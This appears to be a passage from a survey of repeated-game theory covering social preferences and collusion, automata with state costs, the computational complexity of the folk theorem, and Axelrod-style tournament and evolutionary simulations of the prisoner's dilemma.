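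With θ = 0 the critical discount factor is 9/17, or about 0.53. With θ = 1/3 for both it is 0.57, and it approaches 1 as θ does. Again, two effects work in opposite directions. Relative pay makes cheating more attractive, because cheating hurts the rival, but it also makes the one-shot equilibrium more competitive and so worse to fall back to. The first effect is larger. Matsumura and Matsushima reached the same conclusion in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* (2012), and found collusion less stable when firms choose quantities than when they choose prices.

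Guigou and de Lamirande find, however, that for a given average θ, collusion is easier when the two managers' contracts differ. If one manager has θ = 2/3 and the other 0, the threshold is 0.56, compared with 0.57 when both have θ = 1/3, provided that the more aggressive manager gets a larger share of the market (here 62.5%). The difference is small, but it goes against the usual view that asymmetry makes collusion harder.

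### Returning kindness and harm

Reciprocity combines goodwill towards those who behave well with ill will towards those who don't. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*, modelled firms that set prices repeatedly and give each rival's profit a weight that rises with the price they expect that rival to charge. They proved that reciprocity lowers the critical discount factor for collusion if firms regard the collusive price as kind and the price charged during punishment as unkind or neutral. The proof also requires that the ill will not be too strong. With two firms, each must care less about hurting its rival than about its own profit.

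The same idea works in the running example. Suppose a player gives the other's money a weight of +w when expecting cooperation and −v when expecting defection. Then mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w, defecting on a cooperator 5, and mutual defection 1 − v, so grim trigger needs only

δ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 + v).

Players who reciprocate are like altruists while cooperation lasts and like spiteful players once it ends. Unlike altruists, they are always willing to punish, so the formula also holds beyond 1/4. Reciprocity and concern for relative profit both involve a negative weight on a rival's payoff, but they have opposite effects on collusion because the reciprocal player's ill will appears only after someone cheats, whereas a manager on relative pay gains from a rival's losses all the time.

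| What players care about | Critical discount factor at weight 0.1 | At weight 0.25 | At weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Own money only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Morality | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20, with the lopsided threat |
| Guilt | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Reciprocity (w = v) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The weights measure different things, so the table can't show which motive is most useful. It does show how much even mild concern matters for two players with δ near 1/2. If the players are firms, more cooperation is bad for their customers, as İriş and Santos-Pinto point out.

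### Intentions and moods

When players care about reciprocity, the same cell of the payoff table can have different utilities depending on what the players expected. The standard folk theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed utility for each outcome. In the economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, how much a player wants to help or hurt another depends on the other's intentions, which the player judges from what they believe the other will do and what they believe the other expects of them. For example, Column is being generous if they cooperate while expecting Row to defect, but cooperating only because they expect Row to cooperate too is weaker evidence of goodwill.

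The folk theorem proofs assume that payoffs don't depend on players' beliefs. If they do, the minmax payoff is no longer a property of the game, because it varies with what the offender thinks the punishers intend. A modeller can still check whether particular strategies, with beliefs that match them, form an equilibrium, but can't read the set of possible outcomes off a graph of payoffs.

Rabin's *Fairness in Repeated Games* studies players who want to return kindness and punish unkindness, in long games with a known last round and small stakes in each round. He assumes that these feelings influence behaviour most when little money is at stake. If the payoffs in the running example are in cents, defecting in the last round gains 2 cents, and a player may prefer to return the other's kindness. Cooperation in every round, including the last, can then be an equilibrium, even if the game is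 long enough for the total to be large. Over 10,000 rounds each player would get $300 instead of $100. Rabin also found a lower limit on payoffs that resembles the folk theorem's. In a single small game, people may accept less than their minmax payoff in order to hurt someone, but once the total stakes are large enough they won't do so round after round.

A simpler way to let feelings depend on the past is to give players moods. In *Cooperation between Emotional Players* (2020), players start neutral and become friendly if the other cooperates and hostile if the other defects. A friendly player puts a positive weight on the other's money, and a hostile player puts a negative weight on it. A single act of cooperation makes a hostile player neutral again. This is a stochastic game, because what happens in one round changes the players' moods and therefore their payoffs in the next.

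Under grim trigger, both moods help sustain cooperation. If the weights are 0.2 and −0.2, two emotional players in the running example need a δ of 0.44. A pair with one emotional and one selfish player still needs 1/2, because the selfish player's condition is unchanged. With temporary punishments, players are still hostile when cooperation is supposed to resume, which makes it harder to sustain. Suppose a defection makes players hostile, with a weight of −0.2, but cooperation never makes them more than neutral. A punishment of two rounds of mutual defection then requires a δ of about 0.69, compared with 0.62 for selfish players. Temporary punishments work better than grim trigger when players make mistakes, so this lingering hostility is a drawback.

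### When the last round depends on the first

Backward induction from a known last round treats that round as a separate game. Oechssler (2011) showed in *Finitely repeated games with social preferences* that this approach often fails when players compare their total earnings, because what a player wants to do in the last round then depends on who is ahead. He considers this the sensible assumption when an experimenter pays everyone at the end.

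Two players with a guilt weight of 0.3 play two rounds of the running example without discounting. That weight is too low for them to cooperate in a single game. If Row cooperates in the first round and Column defects, Column enters the second round leading by 5 to 0.

1. In the second round Row defects, because this is better for Row whatever Column does.
2. If Column defects too, the totals are 6 and 1, and guilt reduces Column's utility to 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5.
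3. If Column cooperates, both finish with 5. Column prefers this and lets Row catch up.

Row can foresee all this in the first round. If Column will defect, Row gets a total of 2 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. Defection in both rounds is therefore not an equilibrium, although defection is the only equilibrium of the single game. The players can instead take turns and finish with 5 each.

Oechssler gives similar examples from other games. In one, an investor can keep 2 or entrust it to another player, who can then split 8 equally or keep all of it. If moderately inequality-averse players play this game once, the investor keeps the money. If they play it five times, every subgame-perfect equilibrium includes one round of investment, because the investor is by then so far ahead that giving some money away is attractive. Backward induction still works for altruism and spite with fixed weights,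 because utility is then a sum over rounds and earlier payoffs don't affect what a player wants now.

This also creates a problem for experimenters who give participants new partners every round in order to treat each round as a separate game. If participants care how their total earnings compare with everyone else's, the rounds are still connected.

Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, take the other approach and let players judge fairness round by round. Two players meet for two rounds. Everyone knows that Column feels enough guilt to match whatever Row does, but only Row knows whether Row feels guilt too. In equilibrium, a selfish Row cooperates in the first round to look fair-minded, so a fair-minded Row can't set themselves apart by their first move. If Column was confident enough at the start that Row was fair-minded, Column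 cooperates in both rounds and a selfish Row defects in the second. They call this the "backstabbing" equilibrium and relate it to the drop in cooperation that experimenters often see in the last round.

In the running example, suppose Column has weights of 0.6 for both envy and guilt. Column then cooperates in the second round only if the chance that Row is fair-minded is at least 80%. A selfish Row earns 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 2 if Column had known that Row was selfish. Under some conditions even the victim does better than with full information. Here Column makes more money, 3 instead of 2, but feels worse off, because Column falls 5 behind and envy lowers Column's utility by 3.

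The mechanism resembles the one in which selfish players copy tit-for-tat, but the doubt is more natural because researchers have measured dislike of inequality in many other experiments. However, Duffy and Muñoz-García's result requires Column to be known to be a reciprocator, since a selfish Column would defect anyway.

### Not knowing how much the other cares

Most of these models assume that players know each other's preferences. The critical discount factor for altruists, for example, depends on this assumption. If Row suspects that Column's α might be above 1/4, Row can't be sure that Column would carry out grim trigger. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) find that fairness supports cooperation in more cases when players know each other's preferences than when they don't.

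Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies this uncertainty in a single prisoner's dilemma, where punishment can play no part. Each player knows their own altruism and has a belief q about how likely the other is to cooperate. With the running example's payoffs, a player should cooperate if their own α is at least

(1 + q)/(4 − q).

Players who expect the other to defect cooperate if α, the weight they put on the other's payoff, is at least 1/4. Those who expect the other to cooperate do so only if α is at least 2/3. Trust makes cooperation less likely, because a player who expects cooperation is more tempted to exploit it. A player with α = 0.5 cooperates only if they think the other's chance of cooperating is at most 2/3. The game has one symmetric equilibrium for any shared belief about how α is distributed. If α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/4 and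 2/3, about 54% of players cooperate in that equilibrium.

The effect reverses when the risk of cooperating with a defector is greater than the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Hashidate gives an example with payoffs of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector. A player with α = 0.6 then cooperates only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1, there are two symmetric equilibria: everyone cooperates or everyone defects. The payoffs, the players' altruism and their correct knowledge of its distribution are the same in both, so which one occurs depends only on what the players expect each other to do.

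Full cooperation is the more stable of the two equilibria. If everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player will cooperate, about 14% will want to cooperate, and if they then expect 14%, about 20% will. Expectations that adjust in this way move towards full cooperation from any starting point above zero. But Hashidate also considers players who don't fully trust their own beliefs and so lean towards the pessimistic case. Below a certain level of confidence, they stop cooperating even when their original belief was correct and would have justified cooperating.

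## Proofs with limited memory, costly strategies and limited computing

The players in the previous proofs differ in what they want and what they see, but all have unlimited memory and computing power, which is a strong assumption. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Economists and computer scientists have therefore studied players with little memory, players who pay for complicated strategies and players with limited computing power. Some of these limits destroy cooperation, while others make it possible in games where backward induction rules it out.

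### Strategies as machines

In 1981 Aumann suggested modelling a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule gives the next state for each move the other player might make. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat need two states each.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
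|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | A (start) | Cooperate | A | B |
| | B | Defect | B | B |
| Tit-for-tat | A (start) | Cooperate | A | B |
| | B | Defect | A | B |

The two machines differ only in how they respond to cooperation from state B, where tit-for-tat returns to A and grim trigger stays in B. A strategy needs one state for each different way it can continue, so defecting for three rounds after a defection and then cooperating again takes four states. Some simple rules need infinitely many states. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* gives the example of defecting whenever the other player has defected more often than they have cooperated, which requires keeping a count that can grow without limit.

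Restricting players to finite automata changes little by itself. Suppose the players agree to alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which Row defects while Column cooperates. Each player can use a three-state automaton, with two states to follow the agreement and a third to defect forever if the other player deviates. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, observed that automata like these support every individually rational payoff that players can reach by repeating a finite sequence of outcomes.

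### A charge for every state

Rubinstein then charged players a small fee in every round for each state in their machine, whether or not they used it. Two grim-trigger players cooperate forever, so neither machine ever enters its punishment state. If each state costs 0.01 a round, grim trigger earns 3 − 0.02 = 2.98 against itself, but a one-state machine that always cooperates earns 2.99 against grim trigger, so a player does better by dropping the punishment state. The other player can then earn 4.99 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compared this with institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay when people don't use them regularly.

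In his model the fee is so small that it matters only when two machines earn the same average payoff. He also let players change machines during the game, and defined a semi-perfect equilibrium as one in which neither player wants to change at any point in the actual course of play. This is weaker than subgame perfection in one respect, because it ignores what would happen if a player deviated.

Any two finite machines playing each other eventually repeat a cycle of outcomes. Rubinstein proved that in a semi-perfect equilibrium the players change their moves at the same time during this cycle. If Row made the same move twice while Column switched, Row would be using an extra state to count, and could drop it by treating Column's switch as the signal. When each player has only two moves, the cycle must therefore stay on one diagonal of the payoff table. Either it contains only mutual cooperation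 and mutual defection, in some mix, or the players take turns exploiting each other.

A cycle that includes mutual cooperation can't last. Neither machine has any spare states, so if Row defects in a cooperative round, Column's machine can only jump to another point in the same cycle, skipping the rounds between. The skipped stretch must be better for Row than the cycle's average, because otherwise Row would gain by defecting. If the stretch ends with rounds of mutual defection, they lower its average, so we can drop them and end it at a round of mutual cooperation, where the same reasoning gives another above-average stretch. Laid end to end, these stretches eventually go round the whole cycle, so the cycle would have to be better than its own average, which is impossible.

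Mutual defection and turn-taking remain. In the running example, the players can take turns exploiting each other in any proportion that gives each of them more than 1 on average. The kite of payoffs shrinks to the point (1, 1) and the line between (1, 4) and (4, 1). Turn-taking survives because its threat needs no extra state. A player whose turn it is to exploit keeps defecting until the other cooperates, which uses the same defecting state the machine already needs for turn-taking.

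These conclusions depend on how one measures complexity, and Rubinstein called his own measure naive. In 1990, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram also counted the transitions between states and found that players choose a one-shot equilibrium in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988), Abreu and Rubinstein instead let players choose their machines only once, at the start. The cycle must still stay on one diagonal, but it can now consist of mutual cooperation. They still found a "striking discontinuity", because many equilibria disappear as soon as players care even slightly about using fewer states.

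### How large a charge cooperation can bear

Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, treat the fee as a real expense that players weigh against their payoffs. A player's utility is the average payoff minus λ for every state. Any positive λ removes some of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows:

1. A player can always switch to the one-state machine that defects, which leaves at least 1 − λ after the fee.
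2. Large machines are therefore too expensive. When λ = 0.1, no equilibrium machine can have more than 41 states, because with 42 states even a player who got 5 in every round would keep only 0.8, less than the 0.9 from always defecting.
3. There are only finitely many machines of up to 41 states, so they can produce only finitely many payoffs. The folk theorem allows infinitely many.

Mutual cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium if the players use their punishment states at the start of the game. In Muhammad and Joseph's password machine, a player defects for N rounds and then cooperates as long as the other does. Any unexpected move sends the machine back to the beginning. Two such players defect together N times and then cooperate forever, so the opening does not affect their long-run average payoff.

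Neither player can now gain by dropping the punishment states, because the password requires them. A player has to defect exactly N times and then cooperate. The other player makes the same move in all N rounds, so a machine can tell the rounds apart only by being in a different state each time. It needs N states for that and another for cooperating.

A player can refuse to learn the password and always defect. The password machine then cooperates once in every N + 1 rounds. In the running example, the defector collects 5 in that round and 1 in each of the others. A longer password makes this less profitable but costs more to maintain.

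| Length of password | States needed | Average from always defecting against it | Highest λ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

Cooperation is therefore possible at a cost of up to 1/3 per state. At that cost, players with a two-round password lose a third of their payoff to the cost of their machines. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other design can sustain cooperation at a higher cost. Their proof uses the fact that the two machines in an equilibrium always have the same size. If that size is n, the other machine cooperates with a player who always defects at least once every n rounds, as a password machine does.

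If players can change machines during the game, the password no longer supports cooperation. Once cooperation begins, the opening states are as useless as grim trigger's punishment state, so each player would switch to a single state that always cooperates, and the other would then defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore never a semi-perfect equilibrium when states cost anything. Taking turns exploiting each other is a semi-perfect equilibrium until λ reaches 1, three times the limit for cooperation, although the players' average payoff is only 2.5. Above λ = 2, constant defection is the only equilibrium of either kind. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that this is true above λ = 1, and their computer search of small machines found no counterexample.

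Evolutionary models allow a wider range of payoffs. By Muhammad and Joseph's account, David Cooper showed in 1996 that when state costs are small enough, neutrally stable strategies, which no rare newcomer can outdo, can come close to any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In 2019, Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García extended this to players who discount. These results are compatible with Muhammad and Joseph's finding that every positive λ rules out some payoffs, because Cooper chose a payoff and then made the cost small enough to get close to it, while Muhammad and Joseph fix the cost first. But van Veelen and García also found that a population of constant defectors can resist every kind of newcomer whose share is below a fixed level, so evolution need not lead away from defection.

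None of these models includes mistakes, which would lead players to use the punishment states. Suppose players in the running example slip 1% of the time and respond to each slip with two rounds of mutual defection. A player who dropped both punishment states and always cooperated would get 0 instead of 1 in about two rounds out of every 52, a loss of about 0.04 a round. Keeping the two states is therefore worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.02 a round.

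### Machines too small to count

In a game with a known last round, a short memory can help players cooperate, because they have to count the rounds to defect in the last one. Suppose the running example lasts exactly 100 rounds and no machine can have more than 99 states. A grim-trigger player cooperates in every round until the other player defects, so the other player's machine can recognise round 100 only by passing through 99 other states first. The latest it can first defect is therefore round 99. This gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so there is no net gain. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium and get 3 in every round.

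Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit, and 50 states are enough to do it. A player cooperates for 49 rounds, defects in round 50, and then repeats the same cycle, cooperating in round 51 while tit-for-tat retaliates. The second defection comes in round 100, the last round, so it goes unpunished. The player earns 301 points, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout.

Here the number of states is capped, but using more states within the cap does not lower a player's payoff. Grim trigger therefore works again, because a player has no reason to drop the punishment state.

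Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even when the cap on states is much higher than the number of rounds. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and each machine has at least T^(1/k) and at most T^k states, some equilibrium gives both players within 1/k of the payoff from steady cooperation. For k = 3 and a million rounds, this range runs from 100 states to a billion billion. Machines near the top of the range have enough states to count the rounds, so the players have to follow a pattern of moves so complicated that keeping track of it uses up all the states. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, any noise would make such patterns collapse.

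Neyman later extended the result to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set in the folk theorem, provided that each machine is allowed at least as many states as there are rounds and that the limit for at least one machine grows more slowly than exponentially. If both limits grow exponentially at a high enough rate, they have no effect. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can face at most 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 different histories of the other's moves, or about 10³⁰. Machines with that many states can follow any strategy, so backward induction applies again.

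Unequal memory can affect how harshly players can punish each other. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied zero-sum games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Players with machines of equal size each average 0. A player whose machine is exponentially larger can learn the smaller machine's pattern and win almost every round, but a smaller advantage in size barely raises the player's long-run average. Unequal memory makes no difference in the running example, where the harshest punishment is simply to defect.

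Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, replaced automata with Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers with an unlimited tape to write on. An automaton needs about a million states to count a million rounds, while a Turing machine only has to write down a number with 20 binary digits. Muhammad and Joseph report that cooperation with a known last round is still possible if the size of the Turing machines is limited, but the limit has to be much tighter than for automata.

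### Finding an equilibrium

The folk theorem guarantees that equilibria exist, but players also have to find one. Limited computing power doesn't stop two players from finding one and cooperating. In 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone used the threats from the folk theorem to design a method that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

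With three players, even the harshest punishment can be hard to compute. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* by building a game from a puzzle in which each point in a network must be given one of three colours so that linked points always differ. In the game, two punishers each name a point and a colour. The third player, the victim, wins if these choices break the puzzle's rules or if the victim guesses the point that one of the punishers named.

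If the puzzle has a solution, the punishers can hold the victim to 1/n by choosing points at random and following the solution. If it doesn't, the victim can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minmax payoff accurately would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding that out.

Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium without computing the minmax payoffs is no easier in general. Finding even one equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

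Their proof takes a two-player game and adds a third player, the kibitzer. While the original players choose their moves, the kibitzer picks one player and names a move for that player. The chosen player then pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained by making the named move instead of their own, or receives whatever they would have lost. In the running example, if both players cooperate and the kibitzer names defection for Row, Row pays 2, the difference between 5 and 3. If both defect and the kibitzer names cooperation for Row, the kibitzer pays Row 1.

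The three payoffs always add up to zero, and each player can guarantee an average of at least 0. Row and Column can do this by playing a best reply to each other, and the kibitzer can do it by naming moves for Row with the same probabilities that Row uses. So in any equilibrium, everyone averages exactly 0. If Row and Column were not playing a one-shot equilibrium in some round, one of them could gain by switching moves. The kibitzer could name that switch, collect the payment and average 0 from then on, for a total above 0. Row and Column must therefore play a one-shot equilibrium in every round, however patient everyone is, so a method that finds an equilibrium of the repeated game also finds one of the original game.

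Repetition doesn't help in this game because all three players are already at their minmax payoffs and have nothing to threaten each other with. Borgs and colleagues point out that the result would still hold if each player had a small threat. It also holds for approximate equilibria. Its importance is limited because it describes the hardest games. In many others, including a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, one can see without computation that grim trigger would work.

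### Punishment in code

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, objected that Borgs and colleagues limited the computing power of players who follow the equilibrium, but not of those who depart from it. Players in Borgs and colleagues' model also could not store secret results from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues showed that if all players have limited computing power and a private memory, a fast algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

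They assume that public-key encryption is secure, which means that anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a matching secret key can read it. The strategies work like this:

1. Everyone follows a fixed sequence of moves.
2. If someone departs from it, the others publish encryption keys through their moves, with some moves standing for 0 and others for 1. One of them then chooses a random number, encrypts it for each of the other punishers and sends it in the same way.
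3. The punishers feed the secret number into a formula that produces random-looking moves, and use these to punish the offender from then on. The offender sees everything but can't predict what comes next.

This avoids the hard calculation because the punishers no longer have to randomize independently, and a computer can find the best coordinated punishment quickly. Coordination can also make punishment harsher. In a three-player example of Neyman's, two players who randomize independently can only hold the third to a payoff of 5, but they can hold that player to 4 if they secretly match their choices. They could also do this without encryption if one of them had far more memory than the victim and could learn a long sequence of the other's moves that the victim couldn't follow.

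With unlimited computing power, the kibitzer could work out the secret number, predict both players' moves and collect a payment almost every time. The two papers therefore disagree about what kind of opponent an equilibrium should withstand. It seems more consistent to limit everyone's computing power, as Halpern and colleagues do, since fast methods matter because real players are limited.

Their strategy is harder to imagine in practice, because publishing a 2,048-digit key takes 2,048 rounds if each round carries one binary digit, and the players must be patient enough for this to hardly matter. Halpern and colleagues also give a version with believable threats, in which punishments end and the players keep replacing their keys. The replacements limit what a player can gain by departing from the strategy with a program that happens to contain one of the secret keys.

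### Players who ignore small gains

Another way to relax the assumption of perfect calculation is to let players settle for almost the best payoff. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. In a 1978 manuscript, Roy Radner applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. According to Rubinstein, Radner found that the players could come close to steady cooperation.

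In the running example, the best reply to grim trigger over 100 rounds is to defect only in the last round. This gains 2 points in total, or 0.02 a round. If both players ignore gains that small, they can follow grim trigger and cooperate throughout. In a longer game, the gain per round is even smaller.

Much depends on how players measure the gain from defecting. An extra 0.02 points a round may look negligible at the start, but by round 100 the choice is between 3 points and 5. Suppose instead that in each round players divide the possible gain by the number of rounds left, and ignore it if the result is at most 0.1. They can then cooperate while at least 20 rounds remain, counting the current one, and defect in the last 19. They defect for 19 rounds however long the game is, so they average 2.62 points a round in a game of 100 rounds and 2.96 in a game of 1,000.

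Radner's explanation of cooperation is less convincing than Neyman's in one respect, because it has to assume that players don't care about the extra points they could gain by defecting in the last round. They know which round it is, and defecting would take no effort. In Neyman's model, a machine with too few states can't keep track of the round, so it can't wait until the last one to defect.

### Players who look only a few rounds ahead

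In 1995 Philippe Jehiel modelled a different limit, on foresight. His players take turns to move, forecast only a fixed number of moves ahead and choose what gives them the highest average payoff over that period. Their forecasts are correct for the moves they cover.

Limited foresight can also be applied to the running example, where the players move simultaneously. Suppose a player counts only the next h rounds, including the current one, and gives them equal weight. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns 3h and defecting earns 5 + (h − 1). Defecting is better when h = 1, the two are equal when h = 2, and cooperating is better from h = 3. Short foresight therefore works like impatience. If the discount factor is read as the probability that the game continues after each round, the game lasts two rounds on average at the critical value of 1/2, the same number of rounds at which the player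 with limited foresight is indifferent.

If players know which round is last, backward induction still works with short foresight, as long as their forecasts are correct. Each step requires looking only one round ahead, so nobody in a 100-round game has to consider all the rounds at once.

Jehiel's later concept of analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005) does allow cooperation. Its players know how others behave on average across a group of similar situations, but not how this varies within the group. Suppose each player in a 100-round game groups together all rounds in which nobody has defected yet. If both cooperate through round 99 and defect in round 100, each has seen the other cooperate in 99% of these rounds, and so expects a 99% chance of cooperation in each of them, including the last.

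With that belief, a player in round 99 expects about 7.9 points from cooperating now and defecting in round 100, and about 6 from defecting in both. So each player cooperates until round 100, when both defect and each is surprised by the other's defection. Their expectations are correct on average, which is all that the concept requires. The same plan is an equilibrium in any game of three or more rounds. Defecting from the start is also an equilibrium, since each player then correctly expects the other to defect.

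### Limits that help and limits that harm

Limits help cooperation when they make it harder to profit from defecting. A player who can't count to the last round, or can't tell it apart from earlier ones, can't plan a final defection, and a player who can't break a code can't escape a coordinated punishment. Ignoring small gains also helps, because it removes the motive to defect for them.

Limits harm cooperation when they weaken the threat behind it. If using memory lowers players' payoffs, they have a reason to discard punishments they never use, and players with short foresight may not see the punishment meant to deter them. In a game without a known last round, grim trigger fails if using memory lowers payoffs, but not if memory is only capped. Real players probably face both, since people can remember only so much and find remembering tiresome, and no general theorem shows which effect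 is stronger.

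## Simulations of tournaments, evolution and learning

Researchers use simulations to study which of the folk theorem's many equilibria last. The programmer chooses a set of strategies, decides who meets whom and, in most models, adds a rule that makes successful strategies more common. The result depends on these choices and on the number of players. For example, a process that produces steady cooperation among 1,000 players can fail to do so among 100.

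### Axelrod's second tournament, 25,000 times over

In Axelrod's first tournament, 14 programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score. The second tournament had 63 programs and again used the running example's payoffs. Axelrod announced that each game would end after each move with a probability of 0.00346, so nobody could plan a defection for a known last round. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, well above the 1/2 that steady cooperation needs, so almost any outcome could have been an equilibrium.

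Tit-for-tat won again. It can't outscore its opponent in any single game, because it defects only after the other player has done so, but it won because most other programs ended up cooperating with it. Axelrod put its success down to five qualities: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to beat the other player and it is easy to understand.

Axelrod's result came from a single tournament in which some programs moved partly at random, so luck might have decided it. To measure how much luck mattered, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The code that ran the original tournament is lost, but the 63 programs survive, and the team got them running on modern computers with minimal changes. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, a program by Otto Borufsen won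 31%, and seven others shared the rest. With different random numbers, Axelrod could easily have announced another winner. Borufsen's program is a more elaborate tit-for-tat that tries to escape from mutual and alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting.

Most programs finished close to their original rank. The main exception was Danny Champion's, which fell from second place to twelfth. Its surviving code contains a bug, which Knight and colleagues corrected, and nobody knows whether the bug affected the original result.

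### More rivals and a little noise

The programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75% of their moves. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first time and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. To see how much this helped tit-for-tat, Knight and colleagues added one, two, three or four strategies from a library of 209 newer ones to the original field, in every possible combination, almost 79 million in all. Tit-for-tat still won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

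Tit-for-tat lost its lead when all 209 added programs joined the tournament at once. Programs that computers had trained to score well took most of the top places. They cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents, contrary to Axelrod's advice. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th out of 272, so tit-for-tat finished lower than that.

Noise hurt tit-for-tat even against the original entrants. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking moved to the top. This fits the earlier calculation that two tit-for-tat players who sometimes slip average only 2.25. Knight and colleagues note that the comparison is a little unfair, because entrants who expected noise would probably have written more forgiving programs.

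The rules of entry also affect who wins. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, which a group from Southampton University won by having its programs work as a team. Critics objected that prisoners in the dilemma aren't supposed to communicate. The paper's own study compares 195 strategies across 45,686 tournaments, some of them noisy, because earlier studies had often tested only a few strategies in a few settings.

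### Why no strategy is safe

Players in a tournament face the same rivals whichever strategies win, but in an evolutionary simulation successful strategies spread. Players copy them, or those who use them leave more offspring, so later generations face these strategies more often.

Suppose everyone in a large population plays tit-for-tat in the running example. A newcomer who always defects averages 5 − 4δ, which is less than 3 when δ is above 1/2, so defectors can't spread. But a newcomer who always cooperates gets exactly 3, like everyone else. Selection neither favours nor removes such a neutral newcomer, and its share of the population drifts up or down by chance. If a share x of the population always cooperates, a defector averages

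5x + (5 − 4δ)(1 − x),

which is more than 3 when x is above 1 − 1/(2δ). That is one third when δ = 0.75 and 44% when δ = 0.9. Past that point defectors start to spread, and if unconditional cooperators are common enough, defectors take over.

Defection can collapse in the same way. In a population that always defects, a player who defects first and then copies the other's last move also gets 1 every round, so it can drift in. A newcomer who cooperates twice and then copies gets 0 once against this copier and 3 in every later round. Against a defector, it gets 0 twice and then 1 every round. The newcomer does better than the defectors once these copiers make up about 26% of the population when δ = 0.75, or 10% when δ = 0.9. Cooperation is therefore harder to lose and easier to regain when players are more patient.

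García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion if the game is likely enough to continue and individual and collective interests conflict. In an indirect invasion, a new strategy that earns the same as the established one spreads by chance and gives a second new strategy an advantage. If each state of the machine that plays a strategy lowers the player's payoff, unconditional cooperators can spread without relying on chance.

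García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of finite automata with no limit on their number of states. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and δ was 0.75. Players met in random pairs and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. Occasionally a mutation added or removed a state, or changed a move or a transition. Average payoffs rose and fell as the population cycled between defection and cooperation. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Some earlier simulations reported only the rise of cooperation, possibly because they stopped too soon. One of these ran for at most 1,000 generations, whereas a simulation that did find cycles ran for up to 90,000.

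The theorem applies to players who make no mistakes. A newcomer can be neutral because it differs from the others only in situations that never arise, such as how to respond to a defection. Mistakes make those situations arise. If the population answers each mistake with two rounds of mutual defection, someone who always cooperates earns slightly less than the others, and selection keeps them rare. This is why Boyd could find evolutionarily stable strategies once mistakes were possible. Selection does not protect tit-for-tat in this way, because when mistakes set off feuds, an unconditional cooperator earns more than a tit-for-tat player.

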